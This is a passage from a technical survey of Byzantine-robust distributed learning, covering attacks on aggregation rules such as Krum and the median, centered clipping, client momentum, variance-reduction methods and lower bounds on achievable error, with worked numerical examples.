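The attack works against Krum when ε is small. Suppose six honest clients send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three attackers all send −0.1. Each attacker's score is 0.024 and the best honest client's is 0.030, so Krum returns −0.1, although the honest mean is 0.22. One such step does little harm, but repeating it makes the model steadily worse.

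A large ε works against the coordinate-wise median. With 12 attackers among 25 clients, the median becomes the lowest or highest honest value in each coordinate. Xie and colleagues prove that attackers can then make the expected step point uphill if every coordinate of the gradient is smaller than 29% of its noise. On CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, the median failed with 12 attackers and Krum failed with 11. Attackers could stop the median from making progress just by sending zeros. Xie and colleagues did not test the trimmed mean or Bulyan.

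### Why the server must remember who sent what

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that these failures are unavoidable for a large class of methods. Their Theorem II covers any method whose output would stay the same if the clients' vectors were reshuffled in each round. Krum, Bulyan, the trimmed mean and both medians belong to this class. For any such method there is a strongly convex problem, with curvature of at least μ, on which the expected loss stays above its minimum by at least a constant times

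δσ²/μ,

however long training runs, provided that δn ≥ 4(1 + log t) for t rounds.

The proof constructs two problems that the server cannot distinguish. Suppose there are 200 clients, up to 40 of which may be Byzantine, and σ = μ = 1.

1. In the first problem, all clients are honest. Each sends the gradient θ with probability 29/30 and θ − 5.48 with probability 1/30. The average gradient is θ − 0.18, so the minimum is at 0.18.
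2. In the second problem, every honest client sends exactly θ, so the minimum is at 0. In each round, about seven Byzantine clients send θ − 5.48, and their number varies just as it would in the first problem.

If the server ignores who sent each value, it has the same collection of numbers in both cases, so no output can be right for both. The full proof also has to account for rounds in which the first problem produces more than 40 low values. The condition on n makes it at least 50% likely that no such round occurs.

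A server that kept records could tell the two problems apart. Over 1,000 rounds, each of the 200 clients sends about 33 low values in the first problem, while 160 clients never send any in the second.

This works only if the same clients stay Byzantine. If the attacker could control a different set of 40 clients in each round, it could spread the low values over all 200, and the clients' records would look the same too. Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that no method can then converge to the minimum. They suggest that clients register in advance so that attackers cannot impersonate others. But registration would not help if an attacker kept breaking into new devices. The experiments by Xie and colleagues also don't keep the same clients Byzantine, because they replaced the gradients of a new random set of clients in every round.

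*Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) reduces noise within each round instead of across rounds. Each client computes several gradients before the server updates the model, so the guarantee holds even if the set of attackers changes between rounds. An additional filter protects against a limited number of rounds in which the set changes partway through.

### Centered clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues' centered clipping starts from a reference point v, normally the previous round's aggregate. The server shortens each vector's difference from v to length at most τ, averages the differences and adds the result to v:

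new v = v + (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖).

In the running example with v = (1, 2) and τ = 2, the first five honest vectors are within 2 of v, so clipping leaves them unchanged. It reduces the distance from v to 2 for both the honest vector (3, 3), originally 2.24 away, and the attacker's vector (20, −20), originally 29 away. The output is about (1.59, 1.77), 0.25 from the honest mean, which is closer than the geometric median (0.33) or Krum's choice (0.5).

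The server can repeat the step within a round, using the output as the new v, but this doesn't always help. In this example, a second step gives (1.70, 1.75), which is 0.32 from the honest mean, because the attacker's update has the most influence that clipping allows in each step. One step takes O(nd) time, like plain averaging.

A poor reference point slows the rule down. From v = (−1.5, −2), one step reaches only (−0.27, −0.82), which still points the wrong way. A very large τ gives the plain average, and a very small τ keeps the output near v whatever the clients send.

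The proven guarantee covers at most 10% Byzantine clients. If honest vectors are i.i.d. and the expected squared distance between any two is at most ρ², then after l steps

E‖v_l − x̄‖² ≤ 3·(9.7δ)ˡ · E‖v₀ − x̄‖² + 4000·δρ²,

where x̄ is the honest mean. With 1% Byzantine clients, each step shrinks the first term by a factor of about ten, but with 10% it shrinks by only 3%. If v starts within about ρ of the honest mean, one step is enough.

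The constant 4000, which Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to optimise, makes the bound very weak. The bound is lower than the error of a randomly chosen honest vector only if fewer than one client in 8,000 is Byzantine. They prove the bound for a slightly different procedure, which uses two thirds of the clients to find a reference point and the rest to take the final step, but they expect the simpler version to perform similarly.

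### Choosing τ, and attacks aimed at the reference point

A simple bound shows what τ has to balance. Let a be the distance from v to the honest mean, and V again the spread of the honest vectors. The error after one step is at most

(1 − δ)(a² + V)/τ + δ(τ + a).

The first term is the error from shortening honest vectors, and the second is the error from Byzantine ones. If a² is at most V, the best τ is of order √(V/δ), and the squared error is of order δV. For 4 Byzantine clients among 20 and a² = V, this gives τ ≈ 2.8·√V and a squared error of at most 1.8V. For the trimmed mean, the proven bound is 2.67V. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) uses a similar argument to bound the robustness coefficient of a single clipping step.

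However, the server cannot compute this τ, because V depends on which clients are honest. Networks without a server have the same problem when each computer clips its neighbours' parameters around its own. *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (2024) notes that computing the theoretical threshold requires knowing exactly which computers are honest, and that it is unclear whether an estimate would preserve the guarantee. According to *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024), the threshold is very sensitive, and in experiments it is set by a rule of thumb that the theory does not support.

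Karimireddy and colleagues found the opposite in their own tests, where accuracy on CIFAR-10 was stable for τ = 0.1, 10 and 1000, with one, three or five steps per round. But these tests used the same attacks as their main experiments, none of which relies on enormous vectors. For example, if 11 of 25 clients send −0.1 times the honest mean, the plain average still points in the same direction as the honest mean and is about half as long. A τ so large that it clips nothing could therefore do well in these tests and fail against an attack that sends enormous vectors.

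*Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (2024) studies clipping as a step before another robust rule, not centered clipping. In tests with 15 clients, 3 or 4 of them Byzantine, no fixed threshold worked well in every setting. The best value depended on the attack, the number of attackers and how much the honest clients' data differed. When the data differed extremely, accuracy fell sharply at a threshold of 2, and 20 worked better. The paper proposes an adaptive threshold instead.

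Even with a good τ, attackers can shift the aggregate as far as clipping permits in every round. If no honest vector needs clipping and the attackers always push in the same direction, the aggregate settles at a distance of τδ/(1 − δ) from the honest mean. This distance is 1/3 in the running example, and 1/2 if a fifth of the clients are Byzantine and τ is 2.

Attackers can also exploit the reference point. Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, note that attackers who know the learning rate can estimate the last aggregate from the models the server broadcasts. Their attack, relocated orthogonal perturbation, positions malicious vectors relative to this estimate so that they remain harmful after clipping. It lowered test accuracy by up to 33% and also worked against the trimmed mean and RFA. They argue that centered clipping's good results against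 earlier attacks gave a false sense of security.

Theorem II also applies to centered clipping alone, because the reference point carries information from earlier rounds but not about which client sent what. In tests by Karimireddy and colleagues without momentum, the attack from *A Little Is Enough* significantly reduced accuracy under centered clipping, as it did under the other rules.

### Client momentum

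With client momentum, each honest client keeps a running average of its own gradients and sends that instead of its latest gradient:

mᵢ ← β·mᵢ + (1 − β)·gᵢ.

Each client keeps its own history, so the server doesn't need to store any. If the gradient changes slowly and the noise is independent between rounds, the running average reduces the noise variance to (1 − β)/(1 + β) of its original value.

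| β | Remaining variance | Remaining standard deviation | A steady bias of one original standard deviation now equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1 standard deviation |
| 0.9 | 5.3% | 23% | 4.4 standard deviations |
| 0.99 | 0.5% | 7% | 14 standard deviations |

A Byzantine client can ignore the momentum formula, but it must now reduce its bias to avoid standing out. Ordinary momentum does not have this effect because the server applies it only after aggregating the noisy vectors.

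The drawback of momentum is that it includes gradients computed at earlier parameters. Raising β brings the honest clients' vectors closer together but moves their average further from the current gradient. The learning rate must therefore be small enough that the gradient changes little over about 1/(1 − β) rounds.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that momentum works with any (δₘₐₓ, c)-robust aggregator when data are i.i.d. and the noise has bounded variance. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, the average squared gradient over T rounds is at most of order

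√(σ²/T · (1/n + δ)).

This error goes to zero as T grows, unlike the error in Theorem II. With 100 clients, 10 of them Byzantine, the bound requires about 11 times as many rounds as it would without attackers. The theorem prescribes a smaller learning rate and a β closer to 1 as T or δ increases. Momentum-based variance reduction, covered in the next section, gives a faster convergence rate.

Farhadkhani and colleagues proved convergence for any f below n/2 and any (f, λ)-resilient averaging rule. Their squared gradient is of order

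√(σ²/T · (1/(n−f) + λ²(n−f))).

The guarantee with momentum covers the trimmed mean, both medians, MeaMed, the smallest-diameter average and a slightly modified Krum. Without momentum, none of these rules has such a guarantee unless the noise meets stronger conditions. The choice of rule still affects the speed. For n = 20 and f = 4, the bound requires about 18 times as many rounds with the modified Krum as with the smallest-diameter average. The analysis excludes centered clipping because using it requires knowing σ and having a reference point with a known error.

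Both groups tested momentum on image classification. Karimireddy and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, batches of 32 images and four attacks, including *A Little Is Enough* and inner product manipulation. Momentum generally improved every rule, and centered clipping did best in almost every case. For most of these runs, the paper gives conflicting numbers of attackers, 5 in the main text and 11 in the appendix. The reported shift of z ≈ 1.06 fits 11, since 5 attackers would give about 0.25. Either number (20% or 44% of clients) is well above the 10% that the theorem for centered clipping covers.

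Farhadkhani and colleagues used 15 clients on MNIST and 25 on CIFAR-10, with 5 attackers in the results they highlight. With momentum at β = 0.99, all the resilient averaging rules they tested reached accuracy similar to training without attackers, under all four attacks. Without momentum, attackers could severely disrupt the same rules, particularly with *A Little Is Enough*. But momentum was not enough by itself, since a rule that filters vectors by length did equally badly on CIFAR-10 with and without it.

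Their results for centered clipping were less favourable. Raising β from 0 to 0.99 protected it against *A Little Is Enough* but made it much worse against label flipping, although it could perform well at β = 0.9. The clipping radius τ may be part of the reason. Karimireddy and colleagues say that τ should shrink with the noise, so a radius that suits one value of β may not suit another.

Momentum also does not help with heterogeneity. If a client's data differ from everyone else's, its gradients differ in the same way in every round, and averaging them over time exposes this difference just as it exposes an attacker's bias.

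### Scoring clients over time

The server can also keep the records itself. SafeguardSGD, introduced by Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, adds up each client's gradients over a short and a long window of rounds:

1. For each window, the server finds a client whose sum is within a threshold of the sums of more than half of all clients.
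2. It removes any client whose sum is more than twice the threshold away from that client's sum.
3. It averages the current gradients of the clients that were still trusted at the start of the round.

The thresholds grow roughly with the square root of the window length, as does the accumulated noise from honest workers. A steady bias accumulates in proportion to the window length, so it eventually crosses the threshold. Attackers whose bias is too small to cross it can remain, but they provably do little damage.

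SafeguardSGD tolerates any Byzantine fraction δ below one half. To reach a gradient of length ε, it needs on the order of (δ² + 1/n)/ε⁴ rounds, up to logarithmic factors, compared with (δ + 1/n)/ε⁴ for Karimireddy and colleagues' momentum result. With 10 Byzantine clients among 100, SafeguardSGD's figure is less than a fifth of the momentum figure, although this comparison ignores constants. With small random perturbations and more rounds, SafeguardSGD also provably escapes saddle points and finds approximate local minima.

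The stronger result depends on the stronger assumption that every honest gradient always lies within a fixed distance of the true gradient, which rules out even Gaussian noise. Allen-Zhu and colleagues say the result also holds if large errors are exponentially rare, as they are with Gaussian noise, but they do not include a proof. Heavy-tailed noise would violate even this weaker condition.

In experiments by Allen-Zhu and colleagues, SafeguardSGD generally converged faster and reached higher accuracy than earlier methods. Karimireddy and colleagues found that each attacker can still get one enormous vector into the average, because the server removes a client only from the next round onwards. When four of ten clients sent random values with a standard deviation of 10⁸, SafeguardSGD never recovered, while centered clipping withstood the attack. This weakness seems easy to fix, since Allen-Zhu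 and colleagues had already suggested an extra check that removes clients whose vectors are far from the majority's. A more lasting concern is that their experiments used different thresholds for different attacks, whereas a real attacker can choose the attack after the server has set the thresholds.

*Bant* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, 2026) scores clients using a small dataset held by the server. In each round, the server checks how much each client's gradient would reduce the loss on these data, and combines the result with the client's previous score. The method allows the set of attackers to change between rounds and needs only one honest client in each. The server's data make this tolerance possible but also limit accuracy, because a small sample represents the clients' data imperfectly.

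Bant's memory of past scores protects honest clients that occasionally send a bad gradient, but it also lets a client that behaves well and then attacks keep some of its weight. Bant therefore ignores any gradient that would not reduce the loss on the server's data, whatever the client's score. A second version, AutoBant, does not use past scores and chooses new weights in every round to minimise that loss.

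## Reducing gradient noise with larger batches and variance reduction

A Byzantine client can go unnoticed by sending a vector about as far from the honest mean as the honest vectors are from one another. Reducing gradient noise brings the honest vectors closer together, so an attacker must stay closer to their mean to avoid detection. For a rule with a given robustness coefficient κ, halving the honest vectors' average squared distance from their mean halves the bound on the aggregate's squared error. Client momentum reduces this distance by averaging gradients from past rounds. Clients can also use larger batches, or variance reduction, which corrects each new gradient using gradients of the same examples at earlier parameters.

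### How large the batches must be

Averaging over b independent examples divides the noise variance by b. Blanchard and colleagues suggested using this to meet Krum's condition, η(n, f)·σ < ‖g‖. If σ₁ is the noise in one example's gradient, the condition becomes

b > η² · σ₁²/‖g‖².

For n = 20 and f = 4, η² is 91.2. If one example's noise is ten times the gradient's length, each client needs more than 91.2 × 100 = 9,120 examples per step. Splitting the MNIST training set among 20 clients would give each only 3,000. The required batch size also grows as the gradient shrinks during training, quadrupling each time the gradient's length halves.

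Other rules have conditions of the same form, which Guerraoui and colleagues list. The table applies them to the same example.

| Rule | Squared constant, n = 20, f = 4 | Examples per step must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 91.2 | 9,120 |
| Bulyan with Krum | 91.2 | 9,120 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 16 | 1,600 |
| Smallest-diameter average | 0.5 | 50 |

The smallest-diameter average needs by far the smallest batch, but the server must search 4,845 subsets to compute it. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* still uses this rule in its system because the rule offers practical guarantees at an overhead the paper describes as reasonable. The accuracy of the constants depends on the proofs used to derive them. For example, the median's squared constant is n − f, which falls as the number of attackers rises, even though more attackers cannot make the median more robust.

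The condition may not be necessary in practice. Guerraoui and colleagues obtained reasonable accuracy even when a relaxed version of it did not hold, and suggest that known attacks are weaker than the worst case. They also found that batch size had little effect under attack when clients added no extra noise to protect privacy. This may be because their clients used momentum of 0.99, which already removes most of the noise. Their theory also predicts no effect, but only because the proof bounds the noise of a whole batch by the noise of a single example.

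Larger batches also mean fewer updates if the total number of gradient computations is fixed. *On the Optimal Batch Size for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) shows, in theory and in experiments, that the best batch size then increases with the Byzantine fraction. A simplified calculation gives the idea. Suppose attackers cause a lasting error of κσ₁²/b, and stopping after T rounds leaves an error of A/T. With a budget of C = bT gradients per client, the total error is

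κσ₁²/b + A·b/C,

which is smallest at b = √(κσ₁²C/A). Using the trimmed mean's upper bounds on κ, going from two to four Byzantine clients among 20 raises this batch size by about 80%.

Large batches can lower accuracy even without attackers. The paper addresses this with normalized momentum, which makes step length depend on the learning rate rather than the length of the gradient.

### Cancelling noise with earlier gradients

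Suppose a client has three examples and a model with one parameter, θ. The client has stored each example's gradient at θ = 1, and the server has since moved θ to 0.9. The client picks an example at random, computes its gradient at 0.9, subtracts that example's stored gradient, and adds the mean of all three stored gradients.

| Example | Stored gradient, θ = 1 | New gradient, θ = 0.9 | Corrected gradient |
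|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 9.8 | 0.8 |
| Second | −7 | −7.1 | 0.9 |
| Third | 0 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Mean | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Without the correction, the client would send 9.8, −7.1 or −0.3. With it, the client sends a number within 0.1 of the true mean, 0.8, whichever example it picks. The standard deviation falls from about 6.9 to 0.08. Most of the difference between an example's gradient and the mean at 0.9 was also present at 1, so the subtraction removes it. The remaining noise depends on how far the parameters have moved, and it vanishes as training converges.

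### Byrd-SAGA

Wu, Ling and colleagues introduced this idea to Byzantine-robust learning in *Federated Variance-Reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent with Robustness to Byzantine Attacks* (2019). Their method, Byrd-SAGA, combines an existing variance reduction method, SAGA, with the geometric median. Each client keeps a table with the latest gradient for each of its s examples. In every round, it picks an example, sends a corrected gradient as above, and replaces the stored gradient for that example. The server takes the geometric median of what it receives.

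The theorem covers any Byzantine fraction δ below one half. It assumes that the honest clients' average loss is strongly convex with curvature of at least μ, that its gradient changes at a rate of at most L, and that heterogeneity is at most ζ². It needs no limit on the noise. With C = 2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ) and an exact geometric median, the expected squared distance to the minimum shrinks by a constant factor per round towards a floor:

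- with Byrd-SAGA, 10C²ζ²/μ²,
- with ordinary stochastic gradients and the geometric median, 4C²(σ² + ζ²)/μ².

Because of the larger constant, the bound for Byrd-SAGA is lower only if σ² is more than 1.5 times ζ².

Byrd-SAGA's floor is zero if all honest clients hold the same dataset, but slightly above zero if their data are merely i.i.d. The theorem concerns the loss on the clients' actual examples, and independent samples of s examples give slightly different gradients, so ζ² is about σ²/s. With 1,000 i.i.d. examples per client, Byrd-SAGA's floor is about 400 times lower than the other floor.

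Byrd-SAGA's proven convergence rate is very poor, and far worse than SAGA's even without attackers. The learning rate may be at most μ/(4√5·s²·C·L²). For s = 1,000, L/μ = 10 and a fifth of clients Byzantine, halving the excess squared distance could take about 3 billion rounds. In *Variance Reduction Is an Antidote to Byzantine Workers*, Gorbunov, Horváth and colleagues (2022) trace the poor rate to the proof's need for unbiased gradient estimates, since the output of a robust rule is generally biased.

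In practice Byrd-SAGA ran with ordinary learning rates. Wu and colleagues used 50 honest and 20 Byzantine clients. In logistic regression on one dataset, the variance of the honest messages was of order 0.1 for single examples, 0.01 for batches of 50 and 0.001 for Byrd-SAGA. When every honest client held the whole dataset, Byrd-SAGA's error vanished under attack, while the other methods' errors did not. They also trained a network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons on MNIST for 15,000 rounds. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the geometric median as the aggregation rule throughout.

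| Attack | Single examples | Batches of 50 | Byrd-SAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 98.0 | 96.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 92.5 | 98.0 | 96.4 |
| Sign flipping | 0.03 | 90.3 | 86.4 |
| Zero gradient | 26.2 | 81.5 | 92.4 |

Both ways of reducing noise helped greatly against the last two attacks, but the table does not show which is better. Those two attacks are nearly identical here because each Byzantine client sends −3 times the honest mean in one and −2.5 times in the other, and the geometric median responds mainly to direction. The differences between the two rows may therefore be largely chance. However, Byrd-SAGA used only one new gradient per client per round instead of 50.

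Its main practical drawback is memory use. A client with 1,000 examples and a million-parameter model must store a billion numbers, or 4 GB at 32-bit precision.

### Correcting momentum

Momentum-based variance reduction needs no table. Each client computes gradients on the same batch at the current parameters θₜ and the previous ones θₜ₋₁, then updates its momentum:

mᵢ ← β·mᵢ + (1 − β)·gᵢ(θₜ) + β·(gᵢ(θₜ) − gᵢ(θₜ₋₁)).

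The first two terms are ordinary client momentum. The last term adjusts the old average for the change in parameters, so β can be closer to 1 without making the average out of date. This requires two gradient computations per example.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that this works with any (δₘₐₓ, c)-robust aggregator when data are i.i.d. and the noise has bounded variance. The average squared gradient over T rounds is at most of order

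(L·σ·√(cδ + 1/n) / T)^(2/3).

This goes to zero faster than the 1/√T of ordinary momentum as T grows. Halving the length of the final gradient takes about 8 times as many rounds, versus 16 with ordinary momentum. The correction relies on each batch's gradient changing smoothly between the two parameter settings.

### Byz-VR-MARINA

Gorbunov and colleagues replaced the table with occasional full gradients. In each round of Byz-VR-MARINA:

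1. The server broadcasts its latest aggregate, and every client uses it to update the model.
2. With a small probability p, all clients compute the gradient on all their examples and send it.
3. Otherwise, each client computes how the gradient on a random batch changed between the old and new parameters, and sends the difference, which it may compress. The server adds the previous aggregate to each difference.
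4. The server applies a robust rule to the resulting vectors.

The noise in a gradient difference is proportional to the length of the model's last step, so it shrinks as training converges. Because the estimates are already biased before aggregation, the proof can also handle the bias of a robust rule. The proof assumes smooth losses and limited heterogeneity, but no limit on the noise of individual gradients. The rule must be a robust aggregator that does not require the spread of the honest vectors as an input, such as Krum or a median with bucketing.

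With a suitable learning rate γ and an exact starting gradient, the expected squared gradient after T rounds is at most of order

(Q(θ₀) − Q*)/(γT) + cδζ²/p.

If ζ is zero, halving the gradient's length takes only four times as many rounds. If the loss also satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the gradient's squared length to be at least 2μ times the gap to the lowest loss, that gap shrinks by a constant factor each round. In logistic regression tests where four honest clients and one attacker all had the complete dataset, only Byz-VR-MARINA converged this quickly.

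When the clients' datasets differ, dividing by p can greatly increase the error bound. The usual choice is p = b/s, so that full gradients add only b gradient computations per round on average. With s = 1,000 and b = 10, this multiplies the heterogeneity term by 100. For independently drawn datasets, where ζ² is about σ²/s, the term becomes cδσ²/b, the same order as the error with plain batches of b examples. The bound therefore implies a lower final error than plain batches only if the clients' datasets are more alike than independent samples.

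Rammal, Gruntkowska and colleagues (2024), in *Communication Compression for Byzantine Robust Learning*, removed the factor 1/p by adding each client's difference to that client's own previous estimate instead of the server's aggregate, which contains the attackers' earlier influence. With s = 1,000, b = 10 and no compression, this also reduces the attacker-dependent part of the number of rounds needed to reach a gradient of length ε from about 100·√(cδ)/ε² to 10·√(cδ)/ε². Their second method, Byz-DASHA-PAGE, reduces it to about 3·√(cδ)/ε².

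### Clipping gradient differences

When clients send gradient differences, training can also survive rounds in which most of the sampled clients are Byzantine. If no example's gradient changes at a rate above L, an honest difference is never longer than L times the length of the model's last step. In one version of the method by Malinovsky and colleagues, the server shortens any difference longer than twice that limit, so uncompressed honest differences pass unchanged.

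Suppose L = 1, the learning rate is 0.1 and the last aggregate had length 2.5. The model moved by 0.25, so the clipping limit is 0.5. If the rule's output is never longer than its longest input, the aggregate can change by at most 0.5, even when every sampled client is Byzantine. Five such rounds in a row could increase its length to about 6.2. Without clipping, one round could make it arbitrarily long. Centered clipping also limits distances from the previous aggregate, but its radius does not automatically shrink when the model takes smaller steps.

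Clipping does not protect the full-gradient rounds, so in those rounds the server must sample enough clients to keep the Byzantine share within the aggregation rule's limit. If 20% of all clients are Byzantine and the rule tolerates just under half, the server must sample slightly more than 40% of all clients. When p, the probability of a full-gradient round, is small, the learning rate covered by the convergence proof is roughly proportional to p.

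Malinovsky and colleagues tested the method with 15 honest and 5 Byzantine clients, sampling four per round. The attackers behaved honestly except when they made up a majority of the sample, when they pushed the model back towards its starting point. Such a majority, three or four of the four clients, occurs in only about 3% of rounds. Even so, the model remained stuck at the start without clipping, whereas with clipping it converged to the exact solution.

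### What variance reduction does not solve

Full gradients avoid the extra memory use of Byrd-SAGA but require more computation. With s = 1,000 and b = 10, a client in Byz-VR-MARINA computes about 30 gradients per round on average, compared with 10 for plain batches. One round in a hundred requires 1,000 gradients per client, and a synchronous server has to wait for clients to compute them.

The evidence for deep networks is also weak. Malinovsky and colleagues consider standard variance reduction ineffective for neural networks. In their neural network tests, they used client momentum and clipped differences from the last aggregate. Clipping did at least as well as no clipping, but they have no proof for clipping combined with momentum. Variance reduction probably gains little in deep networks because its correction cancels noise only while an example's gradient stays similar as the parameters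 change. Wu and colleagues got good results, but with a very small network.

Like client momentum, variance reduction does nothing about heterogeneity.

Under differential privacy, clients deliberately add noise to their gradients to keep others from inferring individual training examples. Guerraoui and colleagues proved that, with this added noise, no aggregation rule can satisfy a noise-to-gradient condition at every parameter setting. In their harder tests, private training under attack needed batches of at least 1,000 to match the accuracy reached with batches of about 50 without attackers.

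Recent methods need fewer special conditions. Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2025) use stored momentum to handle client sampling without full gradients. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2026) combines two momentum steps with clipping and a robust rule. Its proof requires neither full gradients nor a limit on gradient length, and it holds with high probability, not just on average. Without privacy noise, the remaining error vanishes when ζ is zero. The assumptions are weaker mainly compared with those of other methods that offer both privacy and robustness. The proof requires large errors to be as rare as under Gaussian noise, which is stricter than the bounded variance that Karimireddy and colleagues assume for momentum.

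## Lower bounds: the error no method can avoid

Momentum, larger batches and variance reduction all limit what attackers can do, but some error remains whatever the server does. Most proofs of such lower bounds describe two situations in which the server receives the same messages but the correct outputs differ, so any output is wrong in at least one of them.

### The smallest possible κ

Allouah and colleagues prove that no aggregation rule has a robustness coefficient κ below f/(n − 2f). Suppose n − f clients send 0 and f clients send 1. If the honest clients are the ones that sent 0, their spread is zero, so the rule must return 0. But the honest clients could instead be the f that sent 1 and n − 2f of those that sent 0. Their mean is then f/(n − f) and their spread is f(n − 2f)/(n − f)². The rule still returns 0 because its inputs are the same, so its squared error is f²/(n − f)², which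 is f/(n − 2f) times the spread. For n = 20 and f = 4, the mean is 0.25, the spread is 0.1875, and the ratio is one third.

This proof depends on how strictly the definition treats identical vectors, but a symmetrical example avoids that dependence and gives the same ratio. In it, twelve clients send 0, four send 1 and four send −1. The honest clients could be the zeros and the ones, with mean 0.25, or the zeros and the minus ones, with mean −0.25. The spread is 0.1875 in both cases, and any output is at least 0.25 from one of the two means.

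The trimmed mean's proven κ has the same order as this lower bound, but is 8 times as large in this example and about 6 times as large when attackers are rare. Bareilles and colleagues show that Multi-Krum with m = n − f cannot reach the bound, since its κ is at least 4f/(n − 2f) whenever n > 3f.

### Permanent error when honest clients disagree

The symmetrical example also limits training. Give each of the 20 clients the loss (θ − a)²/2, where a is the number it sent above. The four Byzantine clients compute their gradients correctly, but for a loss of their own choosing. The honest clients' average gradient is either θ − 0.25 or θ + 0.25, so at any final θ its length is at least 0.25 in one of the two cases. Since the heterogeneity ζ² is 0.1875,

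‖∇Q‖² ≥ f/(n − 2f) · ζ²

in at least one case. More rounds do not help, because the clients behave the same way forever, and larger batches do not help, because there is no noise. Choosing at random does not help either, since the two expected squared gradients still average at least 0.0625.

With 100 clients, the lower bound on the error is 0.125ζ² for 10 attackers, 2ζ² for 40 and 24.5ζ² for 49. Allouah and colleagues give its order as (f/n)ζ², which is equivalent unless f is close to n/2. Gradient descent with the trimmed mean matches this order, since its lasting error is at most 4κζ².

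A fixed limit ζ² on disagreement excludes even simple problems. If two honest clients have gradients θ and 2θ, they agree that the best parameter is 0, but their disagreement grows without limit as θ does. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, use a more general condition, called (G, B)-bounded dissimilarity:

average over honest clients of ‖∇Qᵢ(θ) − ∇Q(θ)‖² ≤ G² + B²·‖∇Q(θ)‖².

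In the example, G is 0 and B² is 1/9. With an (f, κ)-robust rule and no noise, the aggregate's squared error is at most κG² + κB²‖∇Q‖². Training makes progress as long as this is smaller than ‖∇Q‖², which is true while

‖∇Q‖² > κG²/(1 − κB²).

Ruan and colleagues prove that robust SGD cannot avoid a lasting error of this order, with or without client momentum. Without momentum, gradient noise adds another unavoidable term, of order κσ²/(1 − κB²), which momentum removes. If all honest clients have the same best parameters, G is zero and disagreement causes no lasting error, provided that κB² is below 1.

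Inserting the smallest possible κ gives f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G². According to Ruan and colleagues, earlier work established a lower bound of this form for all deterministic methods. The bound grows without limit as the Byzantine fraction approaches 1/(2 + B²), which can be well below one half. An example with three clients shows why. One honest client has a flat loss, perhaps because its data contain no information about this parameter. The other honest client has the loss (θ − R)²/2, and the Byzantine client pretends to have (θ + R)²/2. Although G is 0 and B is 1, the server cannot tell whether to aim for R or −R, and R can be arbitrarily large. For n = 20 and f = 4, the same construction rules out every method once B² reaches 3. The trimmed mean's proven κ guarantees convergence only for B² below 0.375.

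*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) treats the aggregate as a gradient with bounded error, so existing results on inexact gradients apply. This approach matches the lower bound on the lasting error under heterogeneity and allows acceleration, which reduces the number of rounds.

### Limited data from one distribution

When all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution, attackers can still hide in the sampling noise. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* proves this for estimating the mean of a Gaussian distribution whose d coordinates are independent and have the same standard deviation. Each client holds s examples and is Byzantine with probability δ, independently of the others. The paper's authors expect the result to extend to a fixed number of Byzantine clients. With constant probability, any algorithm has an error of at least order

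δ/√s + √(d/(ns)).

This bound holds even if every client sends all its data to the server. The second term is ordinary sampling error. The first arises because Byzantine clients can make two close means indistinguishable. If the lower mean is the true one, honest clients produce slightly too few datasets that favour the higher mean, and the Byzantine clients fabricate exactly the missing ones. If the higher mean is true, they do the reverse. The server then receives datasets with the same overall distribution in both cases. Since the attackers only need false data, the bound also covers data poisoning.

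Suppose n = 100, s = 10,000, δ = 10% and the standard deviation is 1. In one dimension, the attackers can disguise a difference of about 0.0028 between the two means, so any estimate is off by at least 0.0014 for one of them. If all million examples were honest, their average would have a standard error of 0.001.

Ignoring dimension and constants, the attackers' term is larger once δ exceeds 1/√n, which is 10% for 100 clients. Including dimension changes the threshold to √(d/n), which is above one half if the model has more than n/4 parameters, as neural networks nearly always do. For such models, the bound does not rule out a method under which attackers add less error than ordinary sampling does.

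The trimmed mean matches the bound in everything but its dependence on d.

### When attackers only slow training

The term δ/√s is permanent if each client's dataset is fixed. If clients draw fresh examples in every round, the amount of data grows with training, and attackers only cause delay. Alistarh and colleagues prove how much. Let the loss be convex on the interval from −D to D, with gradient noise of standard deviation σ. To come within ε of the lowest loss with probability 2/3, any method needs at least on the order of

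D²σ²/ε² · (1/n + δ²) rounds.

The construction uses two straight lines, with slopes ε/D and −ε/D. The first has its minimum at −D and the second at D. An answer on the wrong side of zero has an error of at least ε, so the server's task is to find the sign of the slope. After T rounds, each honest client's average gradient has noise of σ/√T, and attackers can hide a shift of about δσ/√T. The server can identify the sign only when this shift is smaller than ε/D, so T must be at least of order δ²σ²D²/ε². Doubling the Byzantine fraction δ quadruples this bound. The theorem covers fractions below 10%.

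For losses with curvature at least μ, a similar construction with two parabolas gives a lower bound of σ²/(με) · (1/n + δ²). This is essentially the bound from Gaussian mean estimation, with the number of rounds T in place of s.

Their algorithm, ByzantineSGD, matches these bounds up to logarithmic factors and a term that is usually smaller. The server keeps two running averages for each client, one of its gradients and one of the inner products ⟨gᵢ, θₖ − θ₀⟩ between those gradients and the model's displacement from its starting point. The server permanently removes a client if either average strays too far from a median-like reference value, and continues without restarting.

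The second average detects attackers that change direction. Suppose the parameter alternates between θ₀ + 1 and θ₀ − 1, and a Byzantine client adds 1 to its gradient at the first point and subtracts 1 at the second. These errors cancel in the average gradient, but each adds 1 to the inner product.

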